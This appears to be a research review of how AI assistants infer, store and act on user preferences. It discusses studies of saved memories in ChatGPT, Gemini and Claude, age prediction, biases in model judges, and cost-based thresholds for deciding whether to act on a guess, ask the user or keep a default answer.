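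Models also treat facts about a user as relevant when people don't. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people judged that about 20% of the facts they were shown should affect an answer, compared with 40% to 60% for models. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, which made their shared error look like a consensus. Training a small model on human judgments raised the share of its selected facts that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

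Making an assistant use its memory less doesn't solve the problem alone. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the most effective remedies for misuse often made models worse at recalling and applying facts about the user when needed. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) found that assistants already neglect much of what they remember. In their example, an assistant learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then recommends a Thai dish topped with crushed peanuts. Even the best of 16 systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, and the systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy.

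### Preferences that have changed

A correct and relevant belief can also go out of date. In the *HorizonBench* tests, life events changed simulated users' preferences without the users saying so. To do well, a model had to notice that an event might matter, infer the new preference and use it. The best of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested answered only 52.8% of questions correctly.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, stated every change outright, so nothing had to be inferred. In one experiment, they repeatedly reassigned a value and asked for the latest one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave 333 wrong answers, and 331 of them were earlier values of the same item. In conversations about preferences, when the model answered with an old value, a probe could usually still read the current one from its internal activity, so the model had the information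 but didn't use it, as in the Meta study.

Qwen answered with an outdated value more often when an old preference came up again shortly before the question, doing so in at least three-quarters of cases. Marking that mention as historical cut the rate to 25.5%, which supports labelling superseded preferences in memory.

Stronger models handle simple updates well. GPT-5 gave the current value in all 36 tests that contained 256 outdated values. Stronger models can still fail when they must work out the current state from a complicated history. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. Few users' preferences are that complicated, and current assistants probably have more difficulty noticing a change that the user never states.

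Memory systems can make changes in a user's preferences harder to detect. For one experiment, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) instructed models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and it describes deployed systems as having a similar bias. Someone who starts a course and now wants fuller explanations may never contradict the stored note "prefers short answers".

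*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) proposes the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant follows its accumulated understanding of a user instead of the current instruction, without the user's permission. If a user with a long record of wanting brevity asks for a full explanation, the request is much better evidence of what they want now than the record is.

### How a guess confirms itself

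When an assistant acts on a guess about a user's preferences, it changes the evidence it will receive. Suppose that after three brief messages, the probability that the user wants short answers is 46%, and the assistant starts giving them. If the user reads the answers and moves on, the assistant may take this as approval, although the user may not have noticed what was missing.

Suppose users who want short answers accept one without complaint 95% of the time, and other users do so 80% of the time (both figures are invented). Each accepted answer then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.19. After six accepted answers in a row, the assistant should put the probability that the user wants short answers at 70%. If it treated each accepted answer as equal to a brief message, with a ratio of 1.5, it would report 91% and might stop looking for other evidence. Even 70% is too high if some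 users never complain, because their six acceptances all have the same cause.

People who receive two-line replies may also start writing shorter messages, and the assistant would then treat a change it caused as evidence about them.

Recommender systems have the same problem, because people can choose only from what the system shows them. In a 2018 simulation, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt found that training recommenders on choices people made after seeing recommendations made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates a similar loop with language models as users, who choose from the lists they are shown, remember their choices and develop new interests over repeated rounds.

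*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for language models, which learn from people's preferences while also influencing them. It argues that adapting a model to each person keeps the loop but replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. The narrowing in PRISK shows how this could begin. If an answer leaves out most of the useful options, the user's next choice can't reveal an interest in them. PRISK measured only single answers, so it doesn't show how much the effect would grow over months.

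An assistant's questions can limit what it learns in the same way. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, describe a simulated user who avoids spicy food and wants restaurant suggestions for Mumbai. One model soon narrowed its questions to the dishes of a particular Indian state and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Another started with broader questions and learned of the preference on its third. The user answered the first model truthfully throughout, but the model's questions assumed too much.

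An assistant that shortens its answers because it guesses the user prefers them short needs evidence that could prove the guess wrong. To get it, the assistant can occasionally give a fuller answer or let the user choose the length. It can also record which answers it chose to shorten, so that it doesn't later mistake the user's silence about them for a preference.

### Human judges and model judges

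Most of these benchmarks use language models to judge answers, and these judges can be wrong about personalization. Zhang and colleagues gave five models facts about real users that people had already judged relevant to a prompt. Three annotators compared the models' personalized answers with generic ones and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better. On average, answers from the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral, and personalization made some open models' answers worse.

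When the same five models acted as judges, all of them rated personalization more favourably than people did. The strongest judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human ratings (about .37), but the annotators' ratings correlated even less with each other (.325), so the judges' consistently higher ratings may be the more serious problem.

Several of the open models gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning", while people were almost indifferent to such remarks. Models that made these remarks more often in their own answers also tended to score them higher as judges.

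Other tests found similar weaknesses in model judges. In *APM* (2026), a judge scored a large and a small model's answers for personalization, although neither model had any information about the user. The larger model's scores were 16% to 30% higher, apparently because the judge counted general quality as personalization. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared four model judges with real users of a personalized research tool. The judges predicted users' satisfaction no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

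These findings affect the benchmarks differently. PrefDisco's judge graded specific qualities, such as the amount of jargon, so a vague impression of personalization should have had less influence on its grades. If it was still too generous to answers that looked personalized, the true share of harmful combinations would be above 29%. The judges in OP-Bench and PRISK checked for unnecessary personal details and agreement with the user, so they may be too harsh on such answers. Human annotators agreed with about 84% to 90% of the PRISK judgments they checked, but that confirms only that the behaviour occurred. Since people in Zhang and colleagues' study hardly minded an explicit mention, a large loss on these tests may correspond to a smaller loss for users. Wang and colleagues also found that changes in a model's behaviour didn't produce proportional changes in how useful people found its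 answers.

The Meta study's central claim has firmer support because people chose which strategies counted as fitting, and human annotators largely agreed with the model judges' labels. Its figures for user acceptability deserve less weight because they come from a simulated user.

The human ratings are also limited because Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged answers written for someone else. Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers, who usually preferred the tailored answers, judged answers written for themselves. They had also supplied direct evidence of what they liked, while Zhang and colleagues' models worked from facts extracted from old conversations. To find out which difference matters more, researchers would need to have the same users rate answers based on each kind of evidence, without knowing which answers were personalized.

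## What deployed assistants infer and store

Benchmarks mostly test assistants on simulated users. Researchers can find out what a deployed assistant infers about real people by reading the notes it has saved about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this possible because it gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can donate to researchers.

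### What ChatGPT saved

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 80 people, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Of these histories, 65 contained saved memories, which are short notes that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Those 65 histories held 2,050 memories, or about 32 per person.

The researchers searched the message that triggered each memory for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 memories (4%) followed such a request, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. The search may have missed some requests, because an instruction such as "from now on, use bullet points" contains none of the phrases the paper lists. Those phrases are also all English, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

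Memories that users didn't ask ChatGPT to save can still record facts they stated rather than guesses about them. For example, a user might write "I am preparing for a job interview."

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found a similar result in a larger sample. Of 12,112 memories from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan, only 0.6% showed signs of an explicit request. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and describes the work as a first pass. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. One of his examples of a typical harmless memory, "User prefers concise answers", does not show whether the user had asked for concise answers.

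Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify memories that described a mental state, such as an emotion, desire, intention or belief. It put 52% of memories in this group, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about 93% of the time on a sample. Some of these memories were intimate, such as a note that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. But the most common category was desires, which made up 73% of these memories and 38% of all memories. This category includes ordinary preferences and goals, so it would presumably include a preference for short answers.

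The researchers describe desires as more durable than emotions, and conclude that ChatGPT mostly saves lasting information, although a particular desire can be brief.

### How much of it users had said

The paper's abstract reports that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure comes from a measure of word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's text. It is an average across memories, so it doesn't mean that 84% of memories were accurate. It also depends on how much text the researchers searched:

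| Text searched | Average share of the memory's words found |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the memory | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier messages in the conversation | 63% |
| The same messages and earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history, including earlier memories | 84% |

Longer texts contain more words, so some of this increase would occur even if the extra text were unrelated to the memory. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the memory's three words, "Nirvana", appears exactly in the request. If the user's history also included the memory "User likes hiking", all three words would appear in it, although an interest in hiking is no evidence of an interest in Nirvana. Including earlier memories also makes a repeated mistake look supported, because the second memory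 will match the first.

The researchers used a second measure that comes closer to the question of whether a memory was justified. They gave GPT-4o each memory with the user's history and asked how well the history supported it:

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarized | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

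About seven of an average participant's 32 memories were therefore inferences or had little or no support. Two researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings about 94% of the time. Some ratings were probably too low because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. For example, ChatGPT may have taken a user's name from an uploaded CV.

GPT-4o rated the Nirvana memory "weakly supported". Most people who ask for similar bands probably do like Nirvana, but others may be making a playlist for a friend. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of users like the band and that they are five times as likely as other users to make this request. The probability that this user likes Nirvana would then be 68%. A reasonable guess like this can become misleading when an assistant saves it as a fact.

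A memory can also be a weak inference even when it closely follows the user's own words. Suppose someone running for a train writes "I want a short answer", and the assistant saves "User wants short answers". A judge could fairly call this a paraphrase, but the user was talking about one answer, and the memory will affect many later ones. Measures of grounding test whether the user expressed something like the memory, so a developer needs other evidence to know whether it applies later.

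### Many observations, one wrong explanation

Google gives an example of a large amount of evidence leading to the wrong conclusion. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) announced a feature that lets Google's assistant, Gemini, draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. He warned that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they are there only because they love their son.

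Hundreds of photos taken at golf courses are strong evidence that a user spends time there, but weak evidence of why, because a keen golfer and a golfer's parent could both have them. A single sentence from the user, "I don't like golf," would settle whether they like the sport.

Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes other known problems with the feature:

| What Gemini has to go on | What it may do | What it gets wrong |
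|---|---|---|
| A receipt for heavy metal concert tickets | Suggest similar concerts | The tickets were a present for the user's brother |
| An order for the first book in a series | Recommend the next one | The user returned the book the next day |
| A real liking for coffee shops | Plan a trip to Australia around them | The preference should play a smaller part in the trip |
| Records of a relationship | Suggest an anniversary dinner | The couple have separated |
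| The user's statement "I don't usually eat steak" | Suggest a steakhouse a week later | Gemini overlooked the correction |

Only the first two cases require better evidence about what the user likes. In the third, Gemini infers the preference correctly but misjudges its importance. In the last, it already has the evidence it needs. Google published these examples in January 2026 without saying how often such mistakes occur, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

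### Whether a saved note is true or useful

Saved notes show what an assistant has concluded about a user, but seldom whether it was right. Checking the Nirvana memory would require asking the user. Dash and colleagues compared memories with what users had written, and Garimella had a model classify them, so neither study measured how many were true. A list of memories also can't show which preferences ChatGPT missed.

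Even an accurate memory may not improve any answers. Gemini's "Try without personalization" option, which Google's help page says regenerates a response, could provide evidence on this. But people probably use it mostly when a personalized answer looks wrong, so their choices would make personalization seem worse than it is. A blind comparison by randomly chosen users would avoid this bias.

In the workshop version of their paper, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) caution that their participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific and mostly from the United States and Europe, may not represent users worldwide. Of the 80 participants, 58 were men and 53 were under 35. People willing to donate their entire chat history may also discuss less sensitive subjects with ChatGPT than people who aren't.

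### How memory works now

ChatGPT has changed since these participants used it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list of separate notes is now the "legacy" version, and the newer version continually updates a broader summary of the user. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The percentages from the donated histories may therefore not apply to the newer version.

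The new system may also be harder to study. A researcher could trace each note in the old list to the message that triggered it, but the new summary can combine many conversations and change as new ones arrive. OpenAI says the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers. The list of sources that may appear below a personalized response may also be incomplete.

Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended. It now saves notes under separate topics while the user is chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. This keeps the notes current, but Claude may save a conclusion that the rest of the conversation shows to be wrong. It can revise the note later if it recognizes the new evidence as a correction.

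Google began offering a similar overview in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the overview sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work, interests and preferences. Google officially limits it to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge also found it on a free account outside the country.

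| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | Past chats and the Google apps a user connects | Chats, and tasks in Anthropic's Cowork tool when it runs in the cloud |
| What users can see | A summary, and some of the sources behind a response | A summary by category, with a history of changes | Every saved topic, and links to past chats that Claude refers to |
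| How users can correct it | Edit the summary, tell ChatGPT or mark a source as not relevant | Edit or delete details, or tell Gemini | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude |

Deleting a conversation doesn't always delete what the assistant learned from it. ChatGPT's separately saved memories remain when a user deletes the original chat. Claude's do too, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who deletes a misleading conversation could leave the wrong conclusion in place and remove the evidence that would help them notice it. In Gemini, information can remain in a connected app, so Google tells users to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app.

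These controls help only if people use them. A user who opens the settings will easily spot a wrong employer or city in their stored details. A note such as "prefers concise answers" is harder to judge, because users seldom notice what a short answer leaves out.

### No published minimum

None of these companies' pages on memory gives a minimum amount of evidence for saving or using a preference, whether as a number of observations, a probability or a confidence level. The companies may have internal thresholds, but users and outside researchers can't check them.

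The published criteria concern usefulness. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT decides which available information is relevant to a response. An earlier version, which Dash and colleagues quote, said that ChatGPT might save details that could be useful in future conversations. But a guess that would be very useful if true can have little evidence behind it, so an assistant that selects notes for their likely usefulness needs a separate check on whether they are true.

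The companies publish stricter rules for sensitive subjects. By default, Claude doesn't save information about topics like health, religion or politics. If users turn this on, Claude notifies them each time it saves such information. It never saves some information, such as immigration status, even if the user asks. Woodward writes that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss it if asked.

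Rules about what an assistant may store don't always work as intended. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet GPT-4o classified 7% of the memories as containing information in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health. These memories came from 35 of the 65 people. The figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on whether memories contained personal or specially protected data.

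### Age prediction as a rule for uncertain guesses

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. If OpenAI wasn't confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience" and give adults a way to prove their age. It repeated this rule in December 2025.

OpenAI's rule can treat a user as a teenager even when the user is probably an adult. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to minors and OpenAI requires 95% confidence before treating a user as an adult. If OpenAI knows nothing else about an account, there is a 90% chance that it belongs to an adult, so OpenAI would treat the user as a teenager. This makes sense if exposing a minor to adult content is much worse than restricting an adult.

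OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, lists some of the signals the system may use:

- the general topics a user discusses
- the times of day they use ChatGPT
- how and when they use their account
- how long the account has existed

Most of these are indirect. A teacher who discusses homework every afternoon might look much like a pupil.

The age prediction can also override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. In other cases, a user's own statement is usually better evidence than an inference from behaviour, but a teenager who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to enter a false date. If all adults and half of minors entered an adult's date of birth, that date would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of the user being an adult. An assistant should therefore consider both how clearly users state something and whether they have a reason to misstate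 it, though they seldom have one when they say they want short answers.

The current page describes the system slightly differently from the 2025 announcements. It says that ChatGPT turns on teen protections if it predicts that an account may belong to someone under 18, but it doesn't repeat the default for uncertain cases. The difference matters most for new adult users, because the earlier rule could restrict them when OpenAI knew too little about them, while the rule on the current page seems to require some sign that they are young. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began giving the teen version to every user under 18 it could detect.

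### When the system gets an adult's age wrong

OpenAI says that age prediction is "not perfect" and that an updated prediction can move a user from the adult version to the teen one. The account stays active, with extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. OpenAI emails the user and invites them to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it confirms the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

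This gives adults a reliable remedy, but they may have to show an identity document to undo a guess that OpenAI made from indirect evidence, which is much more demanding than correcting a note about Nirvana.

OpenAI's page gives no figure for how many adults the system misclassifies. The number could be large even if the system is fairly accurate, because most accounts probably belong to adults. Consider 1,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to minors, and two invented settings:

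| | Stricter test for "under 18" | Looser test for "under 18" |
|---|---|---|
| Minors the system identifies | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Adults it misclassifies | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Share of restricted users who are adults | 33% | 65% |

The looser test protects eight more minors and restricts 135 more adults.

Verification results wouldn't give OpenAI a reliable error rate either. Some misclassified adults won't notice the restrictions or won't want to show an ID. Teenagers mistaken for adults have little reason to report the error. To measure both kinds of error, OpenAI would need to know the true ages of a representative group of users, including those who never asked for a correction.

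### What developers tell their models to assume

Developers also write general rules for how their models should treat users. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should notice when an action depends on an assumption about the user's intent. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) summarizes one of them as "Put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". Another is to treat teenagers as teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". These principles apply once the assistant has reason to think that a user is a teenager, which the age prediction system helps to determine.

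Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate responses when there are signs in a conversation that the user is a minor, but should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive information.

The two companies' approaches differ partly because their users differ in age. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, while Anthropic requires users of its own Claude apps to be at least 18. Minors are therefore probably rarer among Claude's users, so Claude should be less confident than ChatGPT that a user who makes the same ambiguous remark about homework is a minor. OpenAI can also correct a wrong guess by offering a formal age check, while a model that relies only on the conversation has no comparable way to do so.

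## Setting a confidence threshold for acting, asking or keeping the default

The major companies don't publish a confidence threshold for their assistants, but a developer can work one out. It depends on how much better a personalized response is than the default when the guess about the user's preference is right, and how much worse it is when the guess is wrong.

### Gains and losses

Let G be the gain from a right guess and L the loss from a wrong one, both compared with the default response. If the guess has a probability p of being right, acting on it is worth, on average,

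pG − (1 − p)L

The default is worth zero on this scale, so acting is better when

p > L/(L + G)

The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. The ratios below are illustrative. The last column assumes that 20% of users have the preference or attribute and that each cue has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the running example.

| Loss from a wrong guess | Threshold | Example | Cues needed |
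|---|---|---|---|
| L = G | 50% | The user likes bullet points. A wrong guess is a mild annoyance. | 4 |
| L = 4G | 80% | The user wants short answers. A wrong guess may leave out something useful. | 7 |
| L = 19G | 95% | The user is a nurse and needs no dosage warnings. A wrong guess could lead to an overdose. | 11 |

Three brief messages bring the probability that a user wants short answers to 46%, which is too low even for the first row.

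Horvitz derived this kind of threshold in 1999 for LookOut, the scheduling program. He also showed that it should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. Similarly, wrongly assuming that a user prefers short answers does little harm when the question is about a film and much more when it is about running a generator indoors, so an assistant might need 60% confidence for the first and 95% for the second. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a similar point: a fixed threshold is guaranteed to be the best rule only if everything else that affects the value of acting stays the same or the rule properly averages over it.

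### When to ask

Suppose the assistant can also ask a question that costs the user c in time and effort and reveals the truth. It then personalizes if the guess was right and keeps the default if it was wrong, so asking is worth pG − c. This is better than keeping the default when p is above c/G, and better than acting immediately when p is below 1 − c/L. Asking is therefore the best option when

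c/G < p < 1 − c/L

With G = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.4, the assistant should ask when p is between 40% and 90%. In the running example, it works out like this:

| Brief messages in a row | Probability | Value of the default | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | −0.20 | −3.00 | Default |
| 3 | 46% | 0 | 0.06 | −1.70 | Ask |
| 6 | 74% | 0 | 0.34 | −0.30 | Ask |
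| 9 | 91% | 0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | Act |

The confidence range for asking narrows as the question becomes more burdensome, and disappears when c reaches 0.8. At that value, the assistant should switch directly from keeping the default to acting at 80% confidence.

Horvitz's analysis also included asking, with one threshold between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting. The upper threshold is similar to the optimal rule that Chow (1970) derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, if a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should decline when the probability of the most likely category is at most 1 − c. An assistant also has the lower threshold, between waiting and asking, because it can fall back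 on a default that adds no loss.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a rule for mistakes of different sizes. The system declines when even its best guess has a higher expected loss than declining. For an assistant, the expected loss compared with knowing the truth is pG if it keeps the default and (1 − p)L if it acts. It should ask when both are greater than c. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this loss expected regret and proposes that people use it to decide whether to ask a clarifying question.

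Users may answer incorrectly because they misunderstand a question or don't know what they want. If answers are right only 90% of the time, the confidence range in which asking is best shrinks from 40–90% to about 62–86%. In that case, the assistant should keep the default after three brief messages.

### Questions with lasting value

An answer that the assistant can use in several conversations is worth more, while the user has to give it only once. If it serves N conversations, the cost per conversation is c/N, and the range widens:

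| Conversations the answer serves | Ask when the probability is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% and 90% |
| 2 | 20% and 95% |
| 5 | 8% and 98% |
| 10 | 4% and 99% |

With a base rate of 20%, an assistant that expects to use the answer in three or more conversations should ask a new user before seeing any cues. This calculation somewhat overstates the value of asking, because the assistant could also learn from the user's behaviour in those conversations. It also assumes that the preference stays the same. If the user wants short answers only today, N is 1 whatever the assistant saves in its memory.

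*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) tested a more general version of this reasoning. Its assistant used a language model to estimate how much each possible answer would improve its final decision, and asked only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. In one test, the assistant had to identify an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10. The researchers compared this method with several simpler rules, including one that kept asking until the model's confidence reached a fixed threshold.

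The best fixed threshold changed with the penalty for asking a question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 90% when the penalty was 0.01 or 0.02 points and 50% when it was 0.10. At 0.20, it was best not to ask at all. The new method beat every tuned rule at the three lowest penalties but did worse than the best of them at the two highest. Overall, it matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 test conditions. A developer who copies a threshold from another product may therefore get poor results even with the same model.

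### Who loses when the assistant doesn't ask

A rule that is best on average can consistently fail users with unusual preferences. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) studied this with a simple model of two clusters of users. Members of one cluster start with the same answer to each of n yes-or-no preferences, and members of the other start with the opposite answers. Each preference then flips with some probability, so individuals can differ from their cluster. For example, the clusters could be travellers who like luxury and travellers on a budget, some of whom splurge on one activity.

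The assistant knows how common each cluster is but not which one a user belongs to. It can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. Each user starts with n points and loses one for every question or wrong guess.

Suppose there are three preferences, 90% of users belong to the larger cluster, and no preferences flip:

| | User from the larger cluster | User from the smaller cluster | Average |
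|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| One question | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Asking nothing gives the best average, but the assistant then gets everything wrong for one user in ten. With 30 preferences, one question would be worthwhile because it would raise the average from 27 to 29. Park and colleagues prove that for some values of n, asking nothing is best on average, however often preferences flip. Questions also lose their value when preferences flip nearly half the time, because the assistant can then infer little about the other preferences from one answer.

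The researchers then used a welfare measure that gives extra weight to users who do badly, with a parameter that sets how much. They applied it to data from 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi. A simulated assistant had to work out which two kinds each person ranked highest, and each question took 0.3 points off that person's score. Four questions gave the best average result. The best number of questions rose to nine when the parameter was 5, and to ten when it was 10. Asking about all ten kinds takes 3 of each person's 10 points but prevents any wrong guesses.

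In the theoretical model, the best number of questions first rises and then falls as concern for the worst-off users (aversion to inequality) grows. A question lowers a user's score as much as a wrong guess does, so asking about everything would leave every user with zero points. The model also assumes that questions burden everyone equally and that the assistant has exact figures for how common each preference is.

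The 40% threshold for asking about short answers has the same weakness. Users who want short answers but write long messages will never reach it, so they will keep getting the default. If a developer gives the gain to these users double weight, the threshold falls to 20%. Asking every user once and keeping the answer for ten conversations lowers the threshold from 40% to 4% without that extra weight.

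### When counting observations works

A developer might use the number of observations instead of a probability, for example by acting only after 20 messages. Doku (2026) tested this approach on predictions of film ratings in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. A system set aside the predictions it was least confident about, and Doku measured the average error of the rest. If the confidence measure is good, this error should fall as the system sets aside more predictions.

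| Ratings to predict | Measure of confidence | Error on all predictions | Error without the lowest 10% | Error without the lowest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By new users | Number of ratings for the film | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Of new films | Number of ratings by the user | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| From a later period | The smaller of the two numbers | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| From a later period | How recent and frequent the ratings were | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
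| From a later period | Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Rating counts worked as a measure of confidence when the problem was missing data, but not when time had passed. Using the count to choose which quarter of the later predictions to set aside left a larger error than keeping them all, so the count was no better than choosing at random. Someone who rated hundreds of films years ago has a high count, but their tastes may have changed since.

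Doku also tried regularly updating the threshold using the most recent ratings, but the average error was slightly worse (1.032, compared with 1.028 for a fixed threshold). Moving a threshold can't help if the system is most confident about the wrong users. Measures of how recent the ratings were worked better, but combining them with the counts did worse than using either alone.

The evidence has limits for assistants, since the failure comes mainly from one dataset and the differences in error are small. The large improvement for new users came from counting the film's ratings, because the users had none. Counting a user's messages is more like the test on new films, where counting the user's own ratings helped very little. A threshold of 20 messages is therefore poorly supported even at cold start, and an assistant needs to check whether a long history still applies.

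### Checking calibration

The formulas work only if the probabilities are right. To check them, a developer can hold back some of the users' choices, such as picks between a short and a long answer with the same content. The assistant gives a probability for each pick based only on what came before it. The developer then groups the guesses by confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Each user's latest choices are the best ones to hold back, because they also show whether the assistant copes when preferences change.

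The developer should do this separately for each kind of preference. In this invented example, the assistant was about 90% confident in 200 guesses:

| Guess | Number of guesses | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The user dislikes emoji | 140 | 135 (96%) |
| The user wants short answers | 60 | 45 (75%) |
| Both together | 200 | 180 (90%) |

The assistant looks perfectly calibrated overall, but its guesses about short answers are right less often than the 80% threshold requires. With L = 4G, acting on them loses an average of 0.25G per user. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each category. An assistant could use a separate threshold for each kind of preference, or treat a stated 90% as 75% when the guess is about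 length.

The check needs a large enough sample. If guesses are right 90% of the time, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 84 and 96 correct ones. With only 20 guesses, a developer could easily mistake 75% accuracy for 90%.

Guesses made with higher confidence should also be right more often. In one of Doku's tests, a hand-tuned score was meant to predict which people who clicked on adverts would buy. People with low scores bought more often (9.3%) than people with medium scores (6.9%), so raising the threshold from low to medium would have made the selection worse. A model fitted to the same information put the groups in the right order.

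### Why a model's own confidence isn't enough

A developer can ask a language model to state its confidence in words or read the probability it assigns to each possible answer, but either measure can be badly wrong. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small open models predicted whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 72 of each user's earlier reactions. The larger model, Ministral 3 8B, was right 54% of the time. It gave its predictions an average probability of 75% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong, so a confidence threshold would hardly have separated the right predictions from the wrong ones.

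A simple rule that used only the share of comments each user had liked before was right 59% of the time. It was also better calibrated, with an average gap of 6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 20 for the model. The 8B version of the model was more accurate than a 3B version but worse calibrated.

Schwager and colleagues then trained the model on about 57,000 reactions from other users. Its accuracy rose to 76%, and the gap fell to 0.6 points. A model can therefore be well calibrated on behaviour this noisy, at least when the developer has plenty of similar data. The paper reports only an overall gap, so calibration could still be poor for particular topics.

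The confidence a model states can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with how many of the items they recommended were really in a catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, whatever the accuracy, and depended mostly on which model was answering. If an assistant's confidence in each guess about a user's preferences also stayed in that range, it would always pass a 50% threshold and never reach a 95% one. Changing the prompt lowered Claude's average confidence on one dataset from 67 to 53, even though more of its recommendations were in the catalogue.

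No single correction to a model's confidence will work for every preference. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A developer who lowered every probability by ten points would make the model even more underconfident on the easiest tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a model's raw confidence often needs explicit correction, which requires data on how often the model was right.

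### Adjusting by degrees

With a single threshold, an assistant may ignore a preference at 79% and follow it completely at 81%. It could instead adjust the response in proportion to its confidence. Suppose that users who want short answers have an ideal length of 100 words, that everyone else's is 350, and that the harm grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. If answers that are too short and too long are equally bad, the best length is the average of the two ideals, weighted by their probabilities. If a short answer is four times as harmful as a long one that misses by the same amount, the best length is

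(p × 100 + 4(1 − p) × 350)/(p + 4(1 − p))

| Probability that the user wants short answers | Best length if both errors are equally bad | Best length if too short is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 words | 335 words |
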